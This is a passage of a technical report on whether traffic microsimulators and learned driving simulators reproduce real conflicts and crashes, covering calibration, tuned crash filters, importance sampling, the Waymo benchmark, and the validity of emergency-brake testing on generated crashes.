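A simulator with the right number of conflicts in the wrong places can give bad advice. Suppose an intersection has 40 rear-end conflicts an hour: 30 at the back of the queue, where drivers come upon stopped cars, and 10 at the stop line. A simulator also produces 40, but with 10 at the back of the queue and 30 at the stop line. The city is considering a warning sign that would halve the conflicts at the back of the queue. (These figures are invented.)

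| | Before the sign | After the sign | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real intersection | 40 | 25 | 38% |
| Simulator | 40 | 35 | 13% |

The simulator matches the real total exactly before the change but underestimates the sign's benefit by a factor of three. Its two errors cancelled out only before the change, and engineers use simulators mainly to predict the effects of changes. Some researchers now compare more than totals. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, a 2026 paper, lists a 2025 highway study by Qu and Wu that compared simulated conflicts with observed ones using vehicles' positions and speeds as well as counts.

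### Calibrating to ordinary driving

One way to avoid this objection is to make a simulator's ordinary driving as realistic as possible, without fitting it to conflicts, and then check whether its conflicts also become more realistic. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification and Calibration of Microscopic Traffic Simulation Using Driver Behavior* (2024) tried this with SHRP2 data. The researchers extracted more than 1,600 hours of car-following by over 1,700 drivers, all in daylight and good weather. They then calibrated VISSIM against the distributions of gaps, accelerations and changes in acceleration in these recordings at different speeds.

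They then simulated 12 stretches of freeway, with default and with calibrated drivers, and compared the simulated conflicts with three years of real crashes. The table shows how much of the variation in crashes from site to site the conflicts accounted for.

| | Default drivers | Calibrated drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 43% | 46% |
| Between the on-ramp and the off-ramp | 72% | 75% |

Calibrating the simulated drivers on one of the world's largest collections of everyday driving made almost no difference. The gain was three percentage points, which could easily be chance with only 12 sites. The researchers called the results preliminary and unsurprising, because they had simulated steady traffic with none of the disturbances that lead to crashes. Their first runs produced so few conflicts that they had to raise the hourly traffic from 8% to 12% of the daily total to get enough to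 analyse. Calibrated drivers might do better in stop-and-go traffic, which the researchers recommended testing.

A smaller study from the same year, *Integrating LiDAR Sensor Data to Microsimulation Model* (2024), had more encouraging results. Researchers mounted a laser scanner at six signalised intersections in Lubbock, Texas, and recorded two hours of evening traffic at each. They calibrated four VISSIM parameters to match how vehicles were distributed across lanes and how their headways, speeds and accelerations varied. The number of simulated rear-end conflicts was a statistically significant predictor of rear-end crashes over ten years at all six intersections. But statistical significance is a lower standard than predicting crashes better than traffic volume alone, which simulated conflicts failed to do in British Columbia. The Lubbock study also covered only rear-end conflicts, the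 kind simulators handle best.

### Is it enough to rank two designs?

Supporters of simulated conflicts can reply that engineers usually need to know which of two designs is safer, not the exact crash rate, and that a simulator that triples the number of conflicts in both designs will still rank them correctly. SSAM was originally intended for such comparisons. The 2008 report proposed that if two designs carry the same traffic, differences in the number and severity of conflicts would indicate which is safer.

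The report's comparison of four simulators gives this argument some support. The researchers modelled five intersections in each, and the table shows the conflicts in one simulated morning peak hour.

| Intersection | VISSIM | AIMSUN | Paramics | TEXAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 271 | 427 | 2,178 |
| 2 | 181 | 997 | 565 | 2,242 |
| 3 | 59 | 128 | 46 | 138 |
| 4 | 78 | 143 | 45 | 206 |
| 5 | 185 | 558 | 352 | 1,972 |

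At intersection 1, the highest count is more than 25 times the lowest, so at most one of these simulators can be close to the real number. Yet all four simulators produce more conflicts at intersections 1, 2 and 5 than at 3 and 4. The rankings are much more consistent than the counts, though this may only reflect how busy each intersection was.

Comparing two designs with the same traffic removes that explanation, and the results were much worse. The researchers simulated 11 pairs of designs with default driver settings. For nine of the pairs, crash history suggested which design should be safer, at least at a given level of traffic. The researchers judged the simulation's result to be "as expected" for only one of the nine, an intersection with and without a separate lane for right turns. They judged six inconclusive and one a source of "good insight". In the ninth pair, the simulation ranked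 the wrong design as safer. This pair compared an interchange with two roundabouts, which crash history suggests is safer, with a conventional diamond interchange, which has signals where the ramps meet the road. In heavy traffic, the simulated roundabouts had 773 conflicts and the diamond had 251. In light traffic, the roundabouts had 22 and the diamond had 53.

A simulator's biases cancel out in a comparison of two designs only if they affect both equally. Crash history indicates that giving left-turning drivers their own green arrow, which protects them from oncoming traffic, is safer than letting them find a gap. In the simulation, the arrow reduced crossing conflicts but increased the total number of conflicts. An engineer who relied on the total would have chosen the more dangerous design. A simulator that produces too few crossing conflicts, as VISSIM did in British Columbia, would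 make the arrow look even less worthwhile. Calibrated simulated drivers might rank designs better than the default ones did, but engineers would need to check this on pairs of designs with known crash records.

### Reference drivers in regulation

Regulators also use driver models to decide what a human could have done in an emergency. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over driving on highways. It requires them to reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver, and describes two models of that driver. If the model avoids a crash in simulation, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated system should have avoided it too.

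These models are benchmarks of good driving rather than average driving, so a difference from ordinary drivers is not a fault in itself. But a model of a competent and careful driver should not do worse than ordinary people who were paying attention. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested this in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, using 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which another car cut in from the next lane. They left out distracted drivers. They also left out drivers who had steered away, because the models can only brake.

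The researchers used counterfactual simulation, which replays a recorded event with one element changed. They removed the real driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and used the model to determine when to brake. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| Compared with the real driver | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
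| braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| did not brake | 4 | 0 |

The competent and careful driver model typically responded half a second later than the human. Once the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, the model waits 1.15 s and then brakes hard if the time-to-collision is below 2 s. The wait is the same however fast the other car is moving, so a car drifting sideways at 0.3 m/s covers about 0.35 m in that time, while one cutting in at 1.5 m/s covers about 1.7 m, or roughly half a lane. All three crashes involved relatively fast cut-ins.

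The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts where both cars will go, and it brakes in proportion to the danger. It typically braked 0.7 s before the human did, and more than 2 s before in five events. Once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. It had no crashes, but Olleja and colleagues argue that even a careful person would not brake at every small sideways movement in the next lane.

The sample somewhat favours the humans, because somebody avoided the crash in every event. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, because the SHRP2 search that supplied the events returned 685 cut-ins, of which only three were crashes.

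A regulator that used the late-braking model as its benchmark could excuse an automated car for a crash that an attentive person would have avoided, while one that used the early-braking model could require the car to prevent crashes that no person could. Olleja and colleagues found only one previous test of the models, which used everyday highway traffic filmed by drones. It showed the Fuzzy Safety Model braking for cars that never left their lane, but it was much less likely to expose the other model's delay, because braking half a second late rarely matters in everyday traffic.

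## Can a simulator be built to get crashes and near-crashes right?

A group at the University of Michigan has twice made a simulator's crash rate match the real one. Both times they adjusted the simulator until the rates agreed, so the match is weak evidence that the simulated crashes happen in the right way or for the right reasons. Matches that nobody tuned the simulator to produce are better evidence, but there are far fewer of them.

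### Drivers who notice too late

An early attempt came from Minnesota. Xin, Hourdos and Michalopoulos (2008), in *Enhanced Micro-Simulation Models for Accurate Safety Assessment of Traffic Management ITS Solutions*, replaced the perfect driver of most car-following models with one who can miss things. Their simulated driver checks the road only once per "scanning interval" and does not respond to anything in between. Even then, the driver notices that the car ahead is getting closer only if its image is growing fast enough. For a car of width $W$ at distance $D$, with closing speed $\Delta v$, the condition is

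$$\frac{W\,\Delta v}{D^2} \ge C$$

where $C$ is the driver's threshold. The fitted thresholds ranged from about 0.001 to 0.005 radians per second. With a threshold of 0.003, a driver closing at 5 m/s on a car 1.8 m wide would notice from about 55 m away. If the approach is too slow to notice in this way, the driver still reacts once the distance has changed by 25%. After noticing, the driver follows rules much like those of the Gipps model. A crash happens when the driver notices too late.

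Xin and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of 48 drivers, using movements extracted from camera footage of a crash-prone stretch of the I-94 freeway. The drivers were involved in, or just ahead of, six rear-end collisions and four near-misses. The researchers then simulated each line of cars together, with only the first car repeating its recorded movements, and checked whether the crash happened again. They report "varying success". The typical error in a car's position was below 1.5 m for all but two drivers.

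This is a demanding fit, but it isn't an independent test, because Xin and colleagues checked each simulated driver against the same recording used to fit it. A model with enough adjustable parameters will tend to crash when it is fitted to a recording that ends in a crash. The fitted values also give some reason for doubt. The scanning interval is supposed to represent inattention, yet it was shorter on average in the freeway recordings (0.52 s) than among nine drivers following one another on a test track (0.88 s). This may be partly because most of the freeway drivers weren't the ones who crashed. The researchers themselves said the calibration might have distorted the parameters.

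The study also did not establish how often its simulated drivers would crash in everyday traffic. The researchers expected this to require very long simulations, because a realistic driver hardly ever crashes.

### A learned simulator with a crash filter

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes NeuralNDE, the Michigan group's first attempt to reproduce a real crash rate. The researchers simulated a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, one of the most crash-prone in the state, where roadside sensors track every vehicle. The simulator repeats the following steps every 0.4 s:

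1. A behaviour network takes the positions and headings of all the vehicles over the past two seconds and outputs a probability distribution over where each will go next. The simulator draws one set of moves from it.
2. A module called the conflict critic checks whether those moves would make any two vehicles overlap. If not, the moves go ahead.
3. If they would, the simulator lets the crash happen with a probability that the researchers have set in advance. Otherwise a safety network changes the moves, pushing the two vehicles apart along the directions they are facing.

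The behaviour network is a Transformer, the design used in today's language models, with vehicles in place of words. It was trained on data from seven hours of a single day, during which about 17,000 road users passed through (Yan, 2023, *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles*).

When the researchers removed the filter, the network's crash rate rose to several orders of magnitude above the real one. The network crashes too often by itself because seven hours of traffic contain very few emergencies to learn from, and because a small position error that would be harmless on an open road can cause a collision in a crowded roundabout.

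Its ordinary driving remained excellent, however. The researchers measured the difference between simulated and real distributions by the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2}$$

This measure is 0 if the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For vehicle speeds, the full NeuralNDE simulator scored 0.040, the version without the safety network scored a slightly better 0.037, and SUMO scored 0.189. Comparing the two versions of NeuralNDE by speed alone would therefore favor the one without the safety network, even though its crash rate was wildly unrealistic.

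### Tuning the filter

The researchers set the acceptance probability by trial and correction. They began with a guess $p_1$, ran the simulator, measured its crash rate $c_1$ and compared it with the real rate $c_{\text{real}}$. After each run $i$ they updated the probability:

$$p_{i+1} = p_i \cdot \frac{c_{\text{real}}}{c_i}$$

Suppose, using invented starting figures, that they begin with a probability of 0.5 and the simulator produces 60 crashes per 10,000 km, when the real figure is 1.21. The next probability is 0.5 × 1.21/60, or about 0.010. If the next run produces 1.5 crashes per 10,000 km, the rule lowers the probability to about 0.008. The researchers repeated this until the simulated crash rate was close to the real one.

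They then calculated an acceptance probability for each type of crash by multiplying the common value by the type's share of real crashes and dividing by its share of simulated ones. If rear-end collisions made up 40% of real crashes but only 20% of simulated ones, the simulator would accept them at twice the common value.

After tuning, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km over about 15,000 simulated hours, compared with a real-world rate of 1.21. The mix of rear-end, angle and sideswipe crashes was also close to the real one, with a Hellinger distance of 0.019.

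Neither match is an independent test. The update rule would bring almost any simulator to the right crash rate, even one with quite the wrong crash mechanism, provided that it initially crashed too often and that the safety network could prevent most of the crashes. In NeuralNDE, the crashes start as prediction errors by a neural network, and the filter lets through the right number of them. The researchers show three crashes that look much like real ones filmed at the roundabout, including one in which a car enters without yielding, but we can't judge from three selected examples how many of the others look as natural.

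The target crash rate was also less certain than the close match suggests. Yan reports that it came from 14 crashes in about 75 days, during which vehicles travelled 116,000 km in the roundabout. By the usual statistics for rare events, 14 crashes are compatible with a long-run rate of about 0.7 to 2.0 per 10,000 km. The estimate could easily be wrong by 40%, which is much larger than the gap of about 3% between the estimate and the simulator's rate.

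### The outputs that nobody tuned

The distance between nearby vehicles, the post-encroachment time and the severity of crashes are more informative, because the researchers didn't tune the simulator to match real data on them. The Hellinger distances between the simulated and real data for these three outputs were between 0.047 and 0.082. These are good matches, although not as close as the one for crash types, which the researchers had tuned.

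The match on distance is the least impressive. The researchers counted any two vehicles less than 10 m apart as a near-miss situation, but cars in a two-lane roundabout routinely queue and travel side by side at that distance. A simulator could match this distribution just by reproducing ordinary traffic.

Severity is not much harder to match. Police recorded 520 crashes at the roundabout over five years, of which 498 injured nobody, 22 caused minor injuries and none was serious or fatal. A simulator in which no crash hurt anyone would have a Hellinger distance of about 0.15 from that record. NeuralNDE's distance was smaller, which suggests that its simulated cars collide at realistic, low speeds. The result gives no evidence about serious crashes, because the roundabout had none.

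Post-encroachment time is the best of the three measures, since it captures how narrowly vehicles miss each other. The match is evidence that close passes at this roundabout are about as common in the simulator as on the road, but it doesn't show that simulated drivers avoid each other as people do. Whenever the filter rejects a crash, the safety network turns it into a close call. The unfiltered crash rate is so high that this must happen to nearly all the crashes the behaviour network predicts. The cars then separate because of a rule for pushing rectangles apart, whereas a person might brake late, swerve or freeze. An emergency braking system would therefore have to respond to different movements in the last second, even if the post-encroachment times were the same.

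A stronger test would be to tune the filter at one roundabout and predict the crash rate at another. The researchers built a second version for a roundabout in Germany, but they compared only its ordinary driving with real data. They also note that people may drive differently around automated vehicles, in which case even a perfect copy of human traffic would need changes before anyone could use it to test those vehicles.

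### Setting human error from crash records

In the group's later simulator, drivers crash because they overlook things, which is a more recognisable reason. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates Mcity, the university's test track, which has six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. The simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with parameters that earlier studies calibrated on the 100-Car data and on recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Drivers following this model alone would never crash, so the researchers gave each one a small probability, at every time step, of ignoring a nearby vehicle, traffic light or sign for a while.

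A two-part account from October 2026 explains how they chose the probabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, start from a base probability for each kind of error and look for a multiplier $I_i$ to apply to it. The predicted frequency of crash type $k$ is

$$\hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\, I_i$$

where $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of error $i$ to that type of crash. They choose the multipliers that bring these predictions as close as possible to the real frequencies, by minimising the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose ignoring the car ahead causes four rear-end crashes per million miles, ignoring red lights causes two angle crashes, and the real figure is three of each. The multipliers would be 0.75 and 1.5. Doubling an error doesn't exactly double the crashes it causes, so the researchers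 keep each multiplier between 0.5 and 2, run the simulator again and repeat.

The simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, describe this as "confirming the fidelity" of the simulation. However, according to the 2025 account, the researchers had set the error probabilities using Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021, the same data that gave the 3.00 figure, so the match shows that the tuning worked. The simulator also matches the mix of crash types and locations in Ann Arbor, but the researchers had tuned those too.

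A statewide average is also a doubtful target for Mcity, which has no public traffic and so no crash rate of its own. The Ann Arbor roundabout had about 195 crashes per million miles travelled inside it, 65 times the statewide rate. That comparison is extreme because the roundabout's rate covers only driving within a dangerous junction. Still, Mcity has nine such junctions in a small area, while the state average includes long stretches of open road.

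A more serious problem is that tuning a simulator to match the real crash rate doesn't ensure that it gets both of the rate's factors right. The crash rate is how often drivers make an error multiplied by how often an error ends in a crash. In the invented example below, a simulator has the right crash rate but gets both factors wrong.

| Per million miles | Real traffic | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
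| Driver errors | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors that end in a crash | 3% | 0.3% |
| Crashes | 3 | 3 |
| Errors without a crash | 97 | 997 |
| Crashes if an automated car fails to avoid half of the errors | 50 | 500 |

The simulator has exactly the right crash rate for human drivers but makes the automated car look ten times worse than it is. This kind of mistake is plausible because drivers who follow the Intelligent Driver Model have no reaction time, so when one of them errs, the others may be better than real people at getting out of the way. The researchers would then have to make errors more common than they really are to get the right number of crashes. If simulated drivers were worse than people at avoiding crashes, the simulator would make the automated car look better than it is.

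Near-misses could reveal the problem, since the two columns differ tenfold on them. But Liu and colleagues report comparisons only for the crash rate and the types and locations of crashes. They had no real data to compare with the simulator's traffic density, vehicle speeds or waiting times at lights. In Part II, they list the realism of simulated human behaviour as one of the main gaps between their tests and the real world.

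### How the Waymo benchmark scores collisions

Developers of learned traffic simulators seldom compare them with crash records. More often they compete on a public benchmark introduced in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). *UniMM* (2025) explains that a simulator receives one second of recorded traffic and has to generate 32 continuations, each eight seconds long. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the benchmark uses these continuations to estimate the probability the simulator assigns to various outcomes, and gives a higher score when the recorded outcome is more probable. It does this separately for measures such as speed, time-to-collision, collisions and distance to the road edge, then combines the results.

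For collisions, such a rule should in principle reward a realistic crash rate. If real drivers crash in a share $q$ of clips and the simulator gives crashes a probability $p$, the average logarithmic score is

$$q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest when $p = q$. In practice, $q$ is tiny. At 30 mph, the 100-Car rate of one crash per 24,000 miles works out at about one crash in 360,000 eight-second clips. A simulator with a perfectly realistic crash rate would produce a crash for a given driver in only about one of every 11,000 sets of 32 continuations. The benchmark can penalise simulators that crash too often, but it can hardly distinguish a realistic crash rate from none.

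Many entrants to the Waymo challenge added components to minimise collisions. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* acknowledges that this may mean collisions are scarce in the data or that "our metrics are limited in some way". *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) assumes that human drivers have almost no collisions, so that it can compare its agents' collision rate with those of leading entries. That assumption is sensible if the aim is to prevent collisions between simulated cars in everyday traffic, but a high score under it is no evidence that a simulator can produce realistic crashes.

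### Making rare events frequent

Even a simulator with the right crash rate is slow to use, because at three crashes per million miles, most of the computing time goes to uneventful driving. The Michigan group speeds up its tests with importance sampling, a statistical method that makes rare events common during the test and then gives each one less weight in the result.

Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a driving episode $x$ in the original simulator, and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered test. The estimated crash rate from $n$ test episodes is

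$$\hat P(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{crash in } x_i]$$

where the last term is 1 if the episode ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. An episode that the test has made 3,000 times more likely counts for only 1/3,000 of a crash.

In Liu and colleagues' version, the software takes each vehicle around the automated car, multiplies the probability of every possible manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash, and adds the results. It then picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the others drive normally. In the 2025 account, the software multiplies the probability of those manoeuvres by 3,000 but caps the result at 10% for collisions at intersections and 1% elsewhere.

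Suppose that, in the original simulator, a driver on the cross street runs a red light in one of every 100,000 crossings, and that the automated car fails to avoid 30% of these drivers. The true crash rate in the simulator is then three per million crossings. Ordinary simulation would need about 30 million crossings to produce 90 crashes. If the test makes red-light running 3,000 times more likely, it happens in 3% of crossings, and 10,000 crossings are enough:

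$$10{,}000 \times 3\% \times 30\% = 90 \text{ crashes}, \qquad \hat P = \frac{90 \times \frac{1}{3{,}000}}{10{,}000} = 3 \text{ per million}$$

The method estimates the original simulator's crash rate with 3,000 times less driving. Liu and colleagues are right to call it unbiased, in the sense that its estimates equal that rate on average. Whether that rate matches the real one depends entirely on $P(x)$.

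Now suppose that real drivers run the light ten times as often as the simulated ones.

| | Simulator is right | Simulator is ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Real drivers who run the light | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Simulated drivers who run it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share during the test | 3% | 3% |
| Crashes in 10,000 test crossings | 90 | 90 |
| Estimated crashes per million crossings | 3 | 3 |
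| Real crashes per million crossings | 3 | 30 |

The test runs identically in both cases, because nothing in the calculation depends on how real drivers behave. Its estimate is ten times too low in the second case, and more testing would reduce the random error but leave this bias unchanged. If the original simulator gives a manoeuvre zero probability, the manoeuvre's weight is also zero, so any crash it causes adds nothing to the estimate. Reweighting also cannot correct a manoeuvre that has the right frequency but the wrong details. If real red-light runners brake at the last moment and simulated ones do not, the 30% will be wrong too.

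How much this matters depends on how close the tested system is to human performance. The Michigan group used importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 laps of the simulated Mcity. In Part II, Liu and colleagues estimate that it would crash about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the software would still crash about 100 times as often as a person. The researchers had also made its task easier by giving it the exact positions of surrounding vehicles, so it didn't have to recognise anything through a camera. A tenfold error would matter much more for a commercial system that seemed slightly safer than a human.

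The same group also tested Autoware in 14 preset situations. It passed six in the 2025 account and a different set of six in the 2026 account. It went from failing to passing when another car cut in or drifted over from the same direction, and from passing to failing when it had to turn left across traffic or merge into a roundabout. The researchers had changed how they selected test cases, which may explain some of the reversals. Changes to the software may also have contributed.

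Simulated drivers can be less accurate when the goal is to find faults than when it is to measure a crash rate. During one lap, another car edged into a small roundabout, and Autoware planned a new path around it and then got stuck. The researchers reported the fault and the developers fixed it. To find this fault, the simulator didn't need to match how often real drivers edge into roundabouts, as long as they sometimes do.

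## What happens to a detector's score when the crashes it is tested on are simulated?

A single realistic case can expose a fault, but a detector's score averages over many cases, so it depends on which failures the simulator produces, how often it produces each kind and how hard they are to catch. Errors in any of these can make a detector look much better than it is. In one comparison, an emergency brake avoided 97% of the crashes that researchers had generated from everyday driving, but only 84% of real ones.

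### How the mix of failures changes recall

Most detectors catch some types of failure more easily than others. Let $w_k$ be the share of failures that belong to type $k$, and $r_k$ the detector's recall on that type. Its overall recall is

$$R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

In an invented example, an emergency brake prevents 95% of type A crashes, in which the car ahead brakes, and 40% of type B crashes, in which a driver comes up fast behind a stationary car. If 90% of the simulated crashes are type A, the brake's recall in simulation is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. If real crashes divide evenly between the two types, its true recall is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%. The brake misses about one real crash in three, compared with about one in ten in simulation. The simulated score is too high even though each simulated crash is exactly as hard to prevent as a real crash of the same type.

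The wrong mix can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second brake prevents 85% of type A crashes and 80% of type B.

| | Simulated mix (90/10) | Real mix (50/50) |
|---|---|---|
| First brake | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Second brake | 84.5% | 82.5% |

An engineer relying on the simulator would choose the first brake, which misses almost twice as many real crashes.

There is a second source of error, because simulated crashes may be easier to prevent than real ones of the same type. Perhaps simulated type B crashes develop more slowly, so that the first brake prevents 70% of them instead of 40%. The simulator would then report 92.5%, which is 25 points too high. The following formula divides the total error into its two parts:

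$$R^{\text{sim}} - R^{\text{real}} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{sim}} - w_k^{\text{real}}\right) r_k^{\text{real}} + \sum_k w_k^{\text{sim}} \left(r_k^{\text{sim}} - r_k^{\text{real}}\right)$$

In this example, the wrong mix of crashes adds 22 points to the reported recall, and the easier crashes add 3. Engineers who know the real mix can correct for it by giving the simulated type B crashes more weight. That lowers the reported recall to 82.5%, which is still 15 points too high because the easier crashes now count for half the score instead of a tenth. Reweighting can't work if the simulator never produces a type B crash.

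### Why most alarms can be false

Recall gives no information about how many alarms are false. For that, engineers use precision, the share of alarms that are true. If a share $\pi$ of all cases are failures, and the detector has recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Suppose one case in 10,000 is a failure and the detector flags 1% of harmless cases. A million cases will contain 100 failures and 999,900 harmless cases, of which the detector will wrongly flag 9,999. Even if it catches all 100 failures, just under 1% of its 10,099 alarms will be correct.

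If half the cases in a test set were simulated failures, the same detector, with a recall of 89.5%, would have a precision of about 99%, compared with 0.9% in use. Its recall and false-alarm rate would be the same in both settings, but its precision would be higher on the test set because failures are 5,000 times as common there as in reality.

When failures are this rare, precision depends mainly on the base rate and the false-alarm rate, so more realistic simulated failures would not solve this problem. For half the alarms to be true at a recall of 67.5%, the detector could flag only about one harmless case in 15,000. Measuring a rate that low requires testing on very many harmless cases.

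### Emergency brakes and generated crashes

The comparison between 97% and 84% comes from Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*. Car makers would like to test emergency brakes in countries that have no detailed crash records, and the researchers wanted to know whether crashes generated from ordinary recordings could fill the gap. They used three sets of rear-end crashes:

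- 134 real crashes on German highways. These came from GIDAS, the German In-Depth Accident Study, whose investigators reconstruct crashes around Dresden and Hanover in which somebody was hurt.
- 378 crashes generated from everyday traffic that drones had filmed on German highways.
- 131 crashes generated from SHRP2 near-crashes in the United States.

To generate a crash, the researchers replayed a recording until the leading car began to brake. From then on, they kept the following car at a constant speed until it hit the leading car, as if its driver had fallen asleep. From the everyday traffic, they used only cases in which the leading car braked at 2 m/s² or harder and the following car was no more than 5 s behind.

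They then replayed all three sets with two simulated automatic brakes. The basic one waits until only immediate hard braking can prevent a crash, then brakes at up to 10 m/s². The other waits longer if the driver could still steer comfortably around the car ahead, which should reduce unnecessary activations. The percentages below are based on the number of crashes that remained.

| Source of the crashes | Basic brake avoided | Later-acting brake avoided |
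|---|---|---|
| Real crashes | 84% | 75% |
| Near-crashes | 91% | 85% |
| Everyday driving | 97% | 89% |

Both brakes did better on generated crashes than on real ones. The basic brake failed to prevent 16% of the real crashes but only 3% of those generated from everyday driving, so a developer who had only the everyday recordings would underestimate its failure rate more than fivefold. The gap between real crashes and those generated from near-crashes is smaller, at seven points. With samples of this size, that could be chance, and Olleja and colleagues call the two results similar. The gap of more than 13 points for everyday driving is too large to explain by chance.

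The generated crashes gave a better estimate of the difference between the two brakes' scores than of either score. The second brake, which waits longer, scored nine percentage points lower than the first on the real crashes, and six and eight points lower on the two generated sets. The first brake scored higher on all three sets, but this is weak evidence that generated crashes can rank designs. The second brake never acts before the first, so it could hardly have prevented more crashes in any set.

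### Why the generated crashes were easier

One reason is the mix of crashes. Olleja (2026) revisits the experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, and explains that more than half of the real crashes were catch-up crashes. In these, a driver comes up behind a stationary or much slower car and reacts too late. The researchers could not generate such crashes because every generated crash began with one car following another and the leader braking. The most common type of real crash therefore had a weight of zero in the recall formula.

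Most of the simulated crashes began with the two cars closing slowly, unlike most real crashes. The initial closing speed was no more than 10 km/h in 89% of the crashes generated from everyday driving, 75% of those based on near-crashes, and only 13% of real crashes. Drivers in dense traffic mostly travel at similar speeds, so recording more of it would add few situations where a faster car catches up with a slower one. Olleja suggests filming the back of a traffic jam, where fast cars meet stationary ones, but a drone would have to be in exactly the right place.

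The generated crashes were also milder than real crashes of the same type. GIDAS contained 46 highway crashes of the simulated type, in which the leader braked and the following driver did not. Their impact speeds were broadly similar to those in the other real crashes and substantially higher than those in the generated ones. However, only seven of the 46 had the detailed reconstruction needed to test a brake, so we can't tell how much of the gap in recall came from the missing catch-up crashes and how much from the generated crashes being milder.

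The generated crashes were too mild because of the situations in which the researchers put the simulated drivers, not because the drivers were too careful. A sleeping driver is almost the worst case. Olleja points out that more realistic drivers, who brake late or weakly instead of not at all, would have made the generated crashes even less like the real ones.

Some of the gap may have other causes. The near-crashes came from American roads of all kinds, and most happened at lower speeds than the German highway crashes. GIDAS also leaves out crashes that hurt nobody, so its crashes are more severe than average, and the brake could well score higher than 84% on all crashes. On the other hand, the simulated brakes worked as well on ice as on dry roads, so even the results on real crashes may be too favourable.

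Olleja and colleagues also measured unnecessary activations by replaying the original recordings with the drivers' own braking left in. The basic brake activated in 4 of the 378 everyday cases (1%), all in slow traffic jams, and in 28 of the 131 near-crashes (21%), so the false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of cases. Neither figure is the rate a driver would experience, because the leader braked fairly hard in the everyday cases, and the researchers acknowledge that many of the near-crash activations may have been justified.

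### When a system works through the driver

An emergency brake acts by itself, but a forward collision warning prevents a crash only if the driver responds. In a simulated test of a warning, the driver model therefore affects both whether a crash would happen without the warning and whether the warning prevents it.

In *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017) replayed 34 rear-end crashes from SHRP2 with a collision warning or an emergency brake added, using several driver models. The share of crashes that the warning prevented differed greatly between driver models built on different principles, though not between similar ones. The choice of driver model had little effect on the result for the emergency brake.

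Suppose, for example, that a car is approaching a stationary one at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the warning sounds when the gap is 40 m. The driver, braking at 7 m/s², needs about 16 m to stop.

| Assumed delay before braking | Gap when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 25 m | stops 9 m short |
| 2 s | 10 m | hits the car at about 33 km/h |

The same warning sounds at the same moment in both rows. It prevents the crash if the driver model's delay is fixed at one second, but not if it is fixed at two. An automatic brake that slows the car at 10 m/s² needs about 11 m to stop it, so it can be applied when only that distance remains, whatever the driver does.

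Kovaceva, Bärgman and Dozza found the same dependence in simulations of drivers overtaking cyclists, where the warning helped more when they assumed that drivers reacted faster and braked harder. Such assumptions are not always well founded. Boda (2017), in *Driver interaction with vulnerable road users*, notes that some earlier simulations represented the driver only by a chosen reaction time. The number of crashes a warning prevents in simulation therefore depends partly on how alert its designers assumed drivers to be.

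### Building crashes from their causes

To judge a warning or a distraction monitor, researchers need simulated drivers who crash for realistic reasons. Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, built a model of rear-end crashes from four known causes:

1. The driver looks away from the road and so brakes late. The researchers took the lengths of these glances from 4,604 glances in everyday SHRP2 driving, the longest of which lasted 6.7 s.
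2. The driver is watching the road but following too closely to stop in time.
3. The driver brakes less hard than the car and the road allow. The braking strengths came from 45 SHRP2 crashes.
4. The driver is asleep or drowsy and doesn't brake at all. The researchers assumed that this causes 10% of rear-end crashes, since published estimates range from 6.6% to 20%.

The first three can combine, as when a driver looks away and then brakes too gently.

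The model also needs a rule for when a driver notices the danger. Like Xin and colleagues' model, it uses how fast the image of the car ahead is growing, but it divides this by the image's angular size $\theta$. With width $W$, distance $D$ and closing speed $\Delta v$ as before, that gives

$$\frac{\dot\theta}{\theta} \approx \frac{W\,\Delta v/D^2}{W/D} = \frac{\Delta v}{D}$$

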